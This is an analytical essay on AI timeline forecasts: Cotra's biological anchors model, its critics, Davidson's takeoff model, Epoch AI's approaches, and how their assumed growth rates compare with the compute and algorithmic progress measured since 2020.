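Cotra's probabilities also depend on her forecast of algorithmic progress, the part of the model she had spent the least time on. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reprints her reasoning, which starts from the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown measured for image recognition. Christiano suggested a halving time of 13 to 36 months for the problems in Grace's survey.

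She chose longer halving times for a transformative model because researchers can't train such models repeatedly to see which methods reduce the compute required, whereas they can work directly on improving the score on a standard test. Progress might also require separate advances in vision, language and the control of movement. She admitted that there was "massive room for judgment" in how much to lengthen the halving times, and that some readers would shorten them instead.

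She set a separate rate and limit for each anchor, because there should be less room to reduce a requirement that is already low.

| Hypothesis | Median in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time | Largest reduction | Median by 2100 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> | 3.5 years | 100 times | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Short horizon | 10<sup>31</sup> | 3 years | 100 times | 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
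| Genome | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 3 years | 1,000 times | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 2 years | 1,000 times | 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
| Long horizon | 10<sup>38</sup> | 2 years | 10,000 times | 10<sup>34</sup> |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 2 years | 100,000 times | 10<sup>36</sup> |

The short-horizon row makes sense only if its actual median in 2020 was about 3 × 10<sup>31</sup>, which supports the earlier guess that Cotra's printed medians are rounded.

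At these halving times, the short-horizon and medium-horizon requirements reach their limits around 2040, and the evolution requirement reaches its limit around 2053. In this simplified version, algorithmic progress stops lowering each requirement once it reaches its limit.

We can use the medians to check the probability for 2050. Developers can afford about 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP that year, which is more than the median requirement under the lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon hypotheses. Each of these hypotheses therefore gives at least a 50% chance that this is enough. Together they have 65% of the weight, so they contribute between 32.5 and 65 percentage points. The long-horizon and evolution hypotheses have 25% of the weight and higher medians than developers can afford, so they contribute at most 12.5 points. The total must lie between 32.5% and 77.5%, and the full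 distributions give 46%.

### The dates and their uncertainty

Cotra's model in *Biological Anchors* gives a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She rounded her own median to 2050. She also published an aggressive and a conservative set of inputs for readers who disagreed with her best guesses. In the conservative set, the largest training run of 2025 costs $300 million instead of $1 billion. If spending doubles every 2.5 years, the lower starting point delays it by about four years, but makes no difference once spending reaches the ceiling.

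In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. She had by then raised her estimate for 2025 to 3.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per dollar, almost ten times the old figure. The V100's successor was two to three times as powerful, large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price she had used, and training runs were using about half of a chip's rated speed instead of a third. Together these corrections raise the estimate by a factor of 6 to 13.5. A tenfold gain would take about eight years from falling hardware prices alone, but only two or three years with growing budgets and better algorithms as well, so the new estimate explains only part of the revision. She had also come to think that training on short examples was more likely to be enough.

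*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* argues that Cotra's distribution of dates is too narrow. Her model treats the compute requirement as very uncertain, but uses a single number for each input that determines how much compute people can afford. In 2050, a dollar would buy 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP if hardware prices halved every two years, but only 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> if they halved every four. Her probabilities leave out this difference of almost two orders of magnitude. Treating these inputs as uncertain would make both very early and very late dates more likely.

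*Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* adds up to four years to such dates, a guess at the time needed for developers to build and train the model and for it to transform the economy.

### The tournament forecasters' inputs

A forecasting tournament in 2022 produced independent estimates for the affordability side of the model. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 "superforecasters", who had done well in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on existential risks. From June to October, they worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and could revise their predictions.

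Three of the questions were close to Cotra's inputs. They were about the lowest price of computing, spending on compute in the largest AI experiment, and the improvement in training efficiency on the image-recognition test that Hernandez and Brown used. The institute and Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers, 31 or 32 per question, into Cotra's spreadsheet but kept her 2020 distribution of training requirements.

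They also made an aggressive version from the most favourable end of the superforecasters' ranges for all three inputs, and a conservative one from the least favourable end.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Aggressive | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar, 2024 or 2025 | 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>, later 3.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 3.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
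| Halving time of hardware price | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 years | 7.5 years |
| Largest training run, 2024 or 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 years | 11.2 years |
| Halving time of requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |
| Probability by 2050 | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| Probability by 2100 | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
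| Median date | 2050 | about 2090 | about 2065 | after 2100 |

Spending made the biggest difference. At the superforecasters' median rate, the largest training run in 2050 would cost about $300 million, compared with $510 billion in the simplified calculation above. Even with their aggressive figures, that run would cost only about $1 billion, which is what Cotra expected for 2025. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, many superforecasters started with current costs and applied a modest multiplier, whereas Cotra asked how much a transformative model would be worth paying for. By 2023, the largest training run had cost more than the superforecasters' median forecast for 2024.

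The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but this barely brought the date forward. When Hadshar and the institute lowered the rate to allow for the difference between image recognition and general ability, the results hardly changed. Cotra's limits on total improvement are a likely reason, since reaching a fixed maximum sooner makes no difference to the probability for 2100 and little to the one for 2050.

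Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the questions. The tournament's questions were about the initial retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the discounts large companies get. Some teams also used outdated prices and unknowingly predicted that computing would become more expensive.

The superforecasters' inputs to Cotra's model imply a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. They clearly didn't accept Cotra's training requirements. Their direct answers also weren't fully consistent. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%, yet they gave growth that fast only a 3% chance by 2100. The exercise is therefore best read as a test of Cotra's model, not as the superforecasters' own forecast. It shows that the model depends heavily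 on how much people are willing to spend. With a much lower training requirement, the same inputs would allow very early dates.

### How much depends on cheaper hardware

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a more basic objection from the blogger nostalgebraist, who argued that Cotra's elaborate model adds little to the assumption that Moore's Law, the long trend towards more powerful and cheaper chips, will continue. If it does, developers will eventually have enough compute for anything, even simulating evolution.

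Nostalgebraist supported this by varying how much hardware could improve. In Cotra's version, a dollar eventually buys more than eight million times as much computation as in 2020, and the probability of transformative AI by 2100 is 78%. If hardware stops improving after a gain of about 860-fold, the probability falls to 52%. If hardware doesn't improve at all, and progress comes only from better algorithms and larger budgets, the probability is 34%.

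Hardware is clearly important in these results, but so are the anchors. Each order of magnitude of hardware progress adds about six percentage points to the probability, as we should expect when the probability is spread over some twenty orders of magnitude. The anchors determine that spread. If Cotra had put all the weight on the lifetime anchor, developers would have had enough compute within a few decades even with no improvement in hardware.

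Alexander replies that continued hardware progress is one of many background assumptions, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first. Given those assumptions, the model is still useful because it calculates *when* developers will have enough compute. This is a good answer to the claim that the model only repeats its premise. But a meteor strike is unlikely, whereas Cotra considered her own hardware forecast shaky after 2040. Nostalgebraist's objection is therefore strongest for her 2100 figure and weaker for earlier dates, which depend on fewer decades of hardware progress and more on the anchors, spending and algorithms.

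In an aside, nostalgebraist also warned that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on very little research. Alexander now thinks this was the more important criticism.

### AI that speeds up its own development

In Cotra's model, AI has no effect on the rate of progress until a transformative model arrives. Davidson changed this in his 2023 report. He reasoned that developers will have AI that can do some of the work of researchers before they have AI that can do all of it, and that the partial automation will bring full automation closer. His simulation repeats four steps:

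1. Spending, hardware prices and algorithms determine the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. This effective compute determines what share of cognitive tasks AI could perform. The compute available to run AI determines how much of that work it actually does.
3. AI labour adds to human labour in the economy and in research on chips and algorithms.
4. Research makes hardware cheaper and algorithms better, and AI's growing usefulness attracts more investment. The next round starts from these new values.

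The size of the feedback depends on how much the tasks still done by humans slow down the rest. In the extreme case where every research task is necessary and none can replace another, automating 20% of them lets people move to the other 80%, so research becomes at most 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as fast. The limit is twice as fast at 50% automation and ten times as fast at 90%. Davidson allows some substitution between tasks, so that doing more of the automated ones partly makes up for doing less of the others.

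The simulation therefore needs two thresholds instead of one. Davidson's central estimate is that AGI would take about 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP with the algorithms of the reference year, and that AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, with about four orders of magnitude less. He defines takeoff as the time from 20% to 100%. If effective compute kept growing by 0.75 orders of magnitude a year, as in the earlier example, takeoff would last 4 / 0.75 = 5.3 years. If automation doubled that rate after the first two orders of magnitude, takeoff would last four years. Davidson's median estimate is about three years.

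The same simulation produces both the date of AGI and the length of takeoff, and the two constrain each other. If the AGI requirement stays at 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP but the gap is eight orders of magnitude instead of four, AI starts helping with research at 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. AGI then arrives sooner, but takeoff is longer. If the gap is only one order of magnitude, AI gives little help until near the end, and takeoff is abrupt. Davidson couldn't measure the gap directly, so he inferred it from evidence such as how ability grows with brain size among animals and with training compute among AI models.

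According to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the feedback moved the median date of AGI from 2053 to 2043, about as large a shift as Cotra's own 2022 revision. Davidson's compute requirement still came largely from Cotra's biological anchors, so his forecast contains most of the same uncertainty about what the brain implies for AI.

Davidson's framework also addresses the criticism that Cotra used fixed numbers for affordability. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an online version of the model that draws 10,000 random combinations of its inputs and reports the spread of results. Users can also enter their own values and see which inputs affect the results most.

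### GATE and the Direct Approach

Epoch AI's later model, GATE, keeps the link between effective compute and the share of tasks that AI can automate, but it calculates investment instead of extrapolating it from past trends. At each moment, the model's economy divides its output between consumption and various kinds of investment, including chips and AI research, in the way that gives people the best outcome over time. If automation is expected to bring a large return, spending on AI rises well before the automation happens.

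This replaces the input on which Cotra and the superforecasters disagreed most. But investors in such a model know much more about future returns than real investors do, so they may commit very large sums far earlier than any company would. GATE also needs an estimate of how much effective compute full automation takes, and we can't get that from economic theory.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) estimates that requirement without a comparison to the brain. It starts from the scaling law for text prediction and estimates how good a model must be before nobody can tell its writing from a person's. If experts can't distinguish a model's scientific papers from human scientists' papers, the model can presumably do much of the scientists' work.

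Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely a person and the model each are to write any given text. On text written by a person, each token gives the judge some evidence that the model didn't write it. The average amount of evidence per token, measured as the logarithm of the odds, equals the avoidable part of the model's loss. If we call this *d*, reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about

ln 20 / *d* ≈ 3 / *d* tokens.

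With an avoidable loss of 0.003, the judge needs about 1,000 tokens to tell the model's text from a human's. For a 10,000-token text, roughly the length of a scientific paper, to pass as human, the avoidable loss has to fall to 0.0003. The scaling law then gives the training compute needed to reach that loss.

This produces an upper bound, because developers may find a cheaper way to automate science than perfect imitation. But the bound is extremely sensitive. Under the law of Hoffmann and colleagues, avoidable loss falls roughly as *C*<sup>−0.15</sup>, so making the text ten times longer multiplies the required compute by

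10<sup>1/0.15</sup> ≈ 5 million.

Epoch AI lowers the compute requirement because human judges are worse than ideal ones. If people need ten times as many tokens as an ideal judge, the requirement falls by the same factor of five million. The calculation also extends the scaling law to losses far smaller than anyone has measured, and assumes developers have enough text to train on.

The Direct Approach estimates the compute requirement without deciding whether a childhood or evolution corresponds to training a neural network. The estimate is still uncertain by many orders of magnitude, and converting it to a date requires the same kinds of projections for hardware, spending and algorithms as Cotra's model.

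## How the forecasts compare with events since 2020

Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet check the dates that Cotra and Davidson gave for it. But their models also assumed yearly growth rates for spending, hardware and algorithms, which Epoch AI has since measured. Crox (2025), in *Takeoff speeds update*, put the measurements into Davidson's model. Alexander applied that work to Cotra's forecast as well in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

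### Growth rates forecast and measured

The Cotra column below follows from the doubling and halving times in the previous section. The other two columns use figures that Crox reports.

| Growth factor per year | Cotra, 2025 to 2040 | Davidson's original inputs | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 | slightly above 1 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
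| Physical compute | 1.9 | about 2 | 4 to 5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 2.3 to 2.6 | 2.5 | about 12 |

Davidson's 1.9 for spending comes from assuming that each year the world economy grows by 3%, the share of it spent on computing by 19%, and the share of that computing used for training by 55%.

Multiplying the measured rates for spending and price gives between 3.4 and 4, a little less than the measured growth of physical compute. Longer training runs probably explain some of the difference, because a developer who runs the same chips for twice as long gets twice the compute. Neither Cotra nor Davidson included this effect.

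Effective compute grows about 12-fold a year at the measured rate and 2.5-fold at the rate Davidson's model assumed. These rates are 1.08 and 0.40 orders of magnitude a year, so a gap measured in orders of magnitude closes 2.7 times as fast as the model assumed. Crox describes AI as scaling five times faster, which is roughly the ratio of the yearly multiples, 12 divided by 2.5, rather than the ratio of the speeds at which the gap closes.

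Alexander gives different totals. He says Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, and that it actually grew 10.7 times a year. The 10.7 is Epoch AI's 3.6 for physical compute, a different quantity from the expected total of 3.6, multiplied by 3.0 for algorithms. His measured total is lower than Crox's because he uses a lower figure for physical compute. His expected total is harder to explain. He says the forecasters assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, so physical compute would have to grow 2.8 times a year to reach his total, well above the rates in the table.

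One possible reason is that Cotra expected much faster growth before 2025 than after it. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train in 2020. The $1 billion training run she forecast for 2025, at 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar, would have used 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which implies growth of 4.2 times a year. Slower growth after 2025 could bring the average over a longer period down to 2.8.

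Cotra's figure for 2025 was a good forecast, correct to within a factor of a few. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the review, quotes a language model's summary of Epoch AI's estimates, which gives about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for GPT-5 and more than 10<sup>26</sup> for GPT-4.5. Grok 4 used about five times as much as GPT-5, or 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. These numbers are second-hand, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion.

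Her forecast of algorithmic progress was much less accurate. The measured rate of 3 times per year is disputed, and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the most extreme of the higher estimates, but few put the overall rate as low as her 1.3. The error also compounds, so the gap between improving by a factor of 3 each year and by a factor of 1.3 is 2.3-fold after one year and more than 4,000-fold after ten.

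### What faster growth does to the date

Cotra's median for a brain-sized network with a medium horizon was 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. That is eleven orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used. At Alexander's two rates, closing the gap takes

11 / log<sub>10</sub> 3.6 ≈ 20 years, or 11 / log<sub>10</sub> 10.7 ≈ 11 years,

which means 2040 or 2031.

This calculation uses only one anchor and assumes that growth never slows. In 2031 the largest run would need about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> physical FLOP, and Crox expects energy to become a serious constraint at around 10<sup>29</sup>. He also expects the cost of the necessary data centres to approach $1 trillion soon after 2030 if spending continues at its current pace.

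The calculation also ignores Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress. She assumed that better algorithms could cut the medium-horizon requirement by a factor of 1,000 at most. At a threefold improvement each year, developers would reach that limit by 2026, but the 2031 date depends on an improvement by a factor of more than 100,000.

These limits matter for Alexander's claim that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. To test the claim, the next table shows when developers could afford the median computing requirement for the medium-horizon case, using the simplified version of her hardware and spending projections from the previous section.

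| Yearly gain from algorithms | With Cotra's limit of 1,000 | Without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2046 | 2046 |
| 1.4 times (her rate) | 2045 | 2043 |
| 2 times | 2045 | 2037 |
| 3 times | 2045 | 2033 |

If we keep Cotra's limit on algorithmic progress, faster progress makes no difference, because algorithms already reach the limit by 2040 at the rate she assumed. Alexander's claim is right only if we correct the limit as well as the rate. Cotra guessed both, and measuring the rate since 2020 doesn't show how far progress can go.

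### Davidson's model with new inputs

The first of Crox's two changes to Davidson's model was to match its growth rates to Epoch AI's. Davidson assumed that each doubling of the resources for software research gives 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Crox kept this assumption and made the resources grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, so that efficiency grows by a factor of about 3 (2.4<sup>1.25</sup>), the measured rate. In his version, efficiency therefore keeps improving at that rate only if research resources keep growing just as fast as he assumed.

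His second change lowered the compute requirement from 10<sup>36</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> effective FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. The table shows how each change affects the date of full economic automation, when AI could readily do any task that people were paid to do in 2020.

| Change to the model | Full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
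| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Alexander overstates the effect of the measurements when he writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once it has Epoch AI's numbers. The new growth rates alone bring the date forward by five or six years, and the rest of the change comes from the lower compute requirement, which nobody has measured.

Crox derived the new requirement from the work that AI could already do. He estimated that systems available in late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development, and he put their effective compute at around 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, two to reach 20% and four more to reach 100%. Starting from 2.5% leaves a little over five orders of magnitude, which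 puts the requirement for full automation at 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP.

Each step is uncertain. For Meta's Llama 3.1, whose size and number of training tokens are public, Crox could calculate the physical compute directly and then multiply by three for each year of algorithmic progress. For o1 and Claude, he had to guess each model's size from the price customers paid. He calls the 2.5% hard to ground in data and uses a range of 1% to 10%. His evidence includes METR's tests, in which the best models of late 2024 did as well on research engineering tasks as people who had worked for about four hours. But people improved much more than the models did with more time, and a test score doesn't measure what share of a researcher's job a model could take over.

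An error in the 2.5% would not change the date much. On Davidson's scale, a starting point of 1% implies a requirement of about 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP, and 10% implies about 3 × 10<sup>31</sup>. Effective compute that grows 12-fold a year crosses that range in about 17 months. The date depends more on the six orders of magnitude, which Davidson based partly on how animals' behaviour changes with brain size. A comparison with brains therefore still affects the forecast, even though Crox no longer takes the requirement from Cotra's anchors.

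Crox varied both numbers, along with the growth rates, in three scenarios.

| | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research that 2024 systems could automate | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Orders of magnitude from 1% to 100% automation | 4.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Growth of physical compute | stays at the current rate | slows from 4 to 2.5 times a year | slows from 4 to 1.5 times a year |
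| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | stays at the current rate | about 3 times a year, slowing later | 1.5 times a year |
| Full automation | 2026 | 2027 or 2028 | 2035 |

The mean of these dates is his headline figure of 2030. He calculated the scenarios in a spreadsheet that leaves out most of AI's help with research, so they don't exactly match the full model's date of late 2028.

In the aggressive scenario, AI can do every economic task by the end of 2026. That will almost certainly prove wrong, since AI was still far from it in October 2026. In the central scenario, AI automates at least 20% of AI research by the end of 2026 and 50% a year later. Judging this forecast will require agreement on how to measure the share, because Davidson weights each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020, and companies don't publish such figures.

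### Current training runs against the anchors

The next table gives the compute of several well-known training runs. The last column shows the physical compute multiplied by three for each year since 2020, so that it can be compared with Cotra's requirements.

| Model | Year | Physical FLOP | Effective FLOP, with 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
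| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>28</sup> |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> |

Developers rarely disclose the training compute of closed models, and the leading models of 2026 are missing here. If growth continued at the rates Alexander measured, the largest training run in mid-2026 would have used about 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> physical FLOP, or 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> effective FLOP.

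The last column depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved by a factor of 1.3 a year, Grok 4's effective compute would be about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. If they improved tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess for recent years, it would be 2.5 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, more than four orders of magnitude higher.

The lifetime anchor is the only one that current runs have clearly passed. In physical compute, Grok 4 used 250 times Cotra's lifetime figure of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Its effective compute is also above her median requirement for this anchor, 10<sup>28</sup>. The other medians are still out of reach at a rate of 3. The evolution anchor is twelve orders of magnitude away on Cotra's figure of 10<sup>41</sup>. (Alexander's review gives 10<sup>45</sup>, which doesn't match her report.)

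Someone who fully trusted the lifetime anchor in 2020 should have given better than even odds that developers could afford a transformative model by 2025. No such model has appeared, but this is evidence against the anchor by a factor of only about two, because nearly half of its distribution lies above the compute that anyone has used. It would lower Cotra's 5% weight on the anchor to a little under 3%. It is even weaker evidence against people who expect a method that learns like a child, since they never claimed that more compute would be enough without that method.

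Some evidence also supports the anchor. Models trained with a few hundred lifetimes' worth of computation can write software that would take a skilled person many hours. This would be surprising if human-level work needed anything near 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP, and it makes the anchors with low requirements more plausible than those with high ones. But today's models are trained on far more text than any person could read, so they are not evidence that machines can learn as efficiently as a child. They fit better with Cotra's assumption that developers would need about 1,000 times a lifetime's computation, or more.

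Developers still do most training on short examples, and the resulting models complete tasks that take hours, which fits Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis. She had already moved toward this hypothesis before ChatGPT was released. According to an abstract of her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022), the prospect of training on short horizons was one reason she raised her probability of transformative AI to 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Her original model had given 8% and 46%.

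Alexander concludes the opposite, that the evidence has ruled out the anchor with a horizon of seconds, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and AGI isn't here. This confuses METR's task time horizon with Cotra's effective horizon length. Her short-horizon hypothesis is about a brain-sized network trained on short examples, and nobody has trained one. Her median for it is 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP, depending on the rounding, and Grok 4 used two or three orders of magnitude less. At Alexander's measured growth rates, the largest runs would reach that median in 2027 or 2028. If AI is still not transformative several years after that, that will be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

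Crox's lower requirement of 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> assumes the algorithms of 2022. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, this is about 2 × 10<sup>33</sup> in Cotra's units, between her short-horizon and medium-horizon medians. The agreement gives her estimates some support because he started from a different kind of evidence, but his estimate could also be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

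### One wrong parameter or too many guesses

Alexander attributes the early error to one important input that Cotra got wrong in an otherwise sound model. He thinks that more compute has driven most of AI's improvement, that the scaling laws have mostly held, and that effective compute has been a useful measure. He adds that the stranger anchors did little harm, because the very high and very low ones cancel out and keeping only the medium-horizon network barely changes the forecast.

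His last point roughly fits the numbers. The simplified calculation gives 2045 for the medium-horizon anchor alone, and Cotra's full model gives 2052. Dropping the evolution anchor would also change little. It contributes almost nothing to her 46% probability by 2050, so sharing out its 10% weight among the other hypotheses would raise that figure to about 51%.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that this is the wrong defence. It gives the example of an economist who forecasts growth of 2.5% from a range of outcomes that runs from the Second Coming, which ends all work, to the arrival of aliens with advanced technology. The two extremes may cancel out, but a prime minister would still doubt the rest of the forecast. The post argues that the evolution anchor, where most of the computation happens in nematodes, is a similar reason to doubt how Cotra chose her anchors.

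The post also explains when multiplying rough guesses works. If an estimate has five factors and each is typically wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the result is typically wrong by a factor of

2<sup>√5</sup> ≈ 4.7.

This approach is good enough for many purposes, but it fails when one factor could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Averaging several anchors doesn't help if the method for choosing them is unsound.

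The analogy with the economist is unfair in one respect. Cotra included the evolution anchor because she wanted a figure that was probably high enough, not because it was dramatic, and giving it some weight is reasonable when nobody knows how much computation is required. But the argument about error still has some force against her model, because her estimate of the requirement could be wrong by ten orders of magnitude and the growth rates compound over decades.

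The two sides also disagree about reasoning models. Each earlier GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 used perhaps twice as much as GPT-4. The post argues that much of the recent progress therefore came from letting models compute for longer when they answer, exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about. Alexander accepts that time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, but thinks the change was too small to count as a new paradigm. A commenter on the post agrees with him, arguing that long reasoning gave about two years of progress almost for free but soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it can't replace larger training runs for long.

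Cotra's calculation did not account for this trade-off between training and running compute. The trade-off sped up AI progress, but training compute still matters, and developers have kept building larger data centres. The omission is therefore better evidence that the model was incomplete than that it was useless.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, identified much of the problem in 2022. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he called Cotra's model overconfident because it used fixed values for inputs such as the halving time of compute prices and the rate of algorithmic progress. He also expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, though he had two more years of data. His version of the model had a median of about 2036.

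The earlier table of dates shows why the fixed values mattered. Without a limit on total improvement, changing the yearly gain from 1.3 to 3 moves the date from 2046 to 2033. If Cotra had given some probability to each rate in that range, and to the limit being wrong, her model would have shown a much larger chance of early dates. Instead, Alexander notes, it gave less than a 10% chance that AGI would come as early as today's median forecast. Cotra published alternative inputs, which show how the answer changes with each guess but not how likely each guess is.

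A single wrong parameter therefore does not fully explain the forecasts' errors. A correct rate of algorithmic progress would not have changed Cotra's medium-horizon date unless the limit had also changed, and correct growth rates move Davidson's date only to 2034. Still, the forecasts were more than guesses. Cotra's model separated what forecasters could measure from what they couldn't, which let Crox replace its growth rates with better ones five years later. Cotra also came close in forecasting the size of training runs in 2025, which was far from obvious in 2020.

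### Dates that nobody has confirmed

Alexander is comparing Cotra's date with other forecasts when he writes that it "no longer seems plausible". He says the updated date of 2030 matches the current mood. Forecasters have now seen six more years of progress than Cotra had, so their opinion is some evidence that she was too cautious, but they may be too optimistic.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find that the field has no resolved forecasts that would show whose methods are reliable. Language models drafted most of the paper's text, and human researchers revised and checked it. The paper reports that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved to earlier dates. This agreement is less convincing because the methods aren't independent, since the forecasters follow the same news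 and read one another's work.

The forecast date also depends heavily on how the target is defined. In the survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires people to put the machines to work, though the two events sound nearly the same. Some people already call today's language models AGI because they can attempt almost any task that involves text, while others will not use the term until AI can do whole jobs. Sarma and colleagues add that even people with the same definition and information often disagree widely about the date.

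Later forecasters have responded partly by choosing narrower targets. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's original model still used effective compute but based the amount required on METR's task time horizons instead of on biology. Its target was an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using the AI. This target is easier to recognise than transformative AI, though a company may never have to make that choice.
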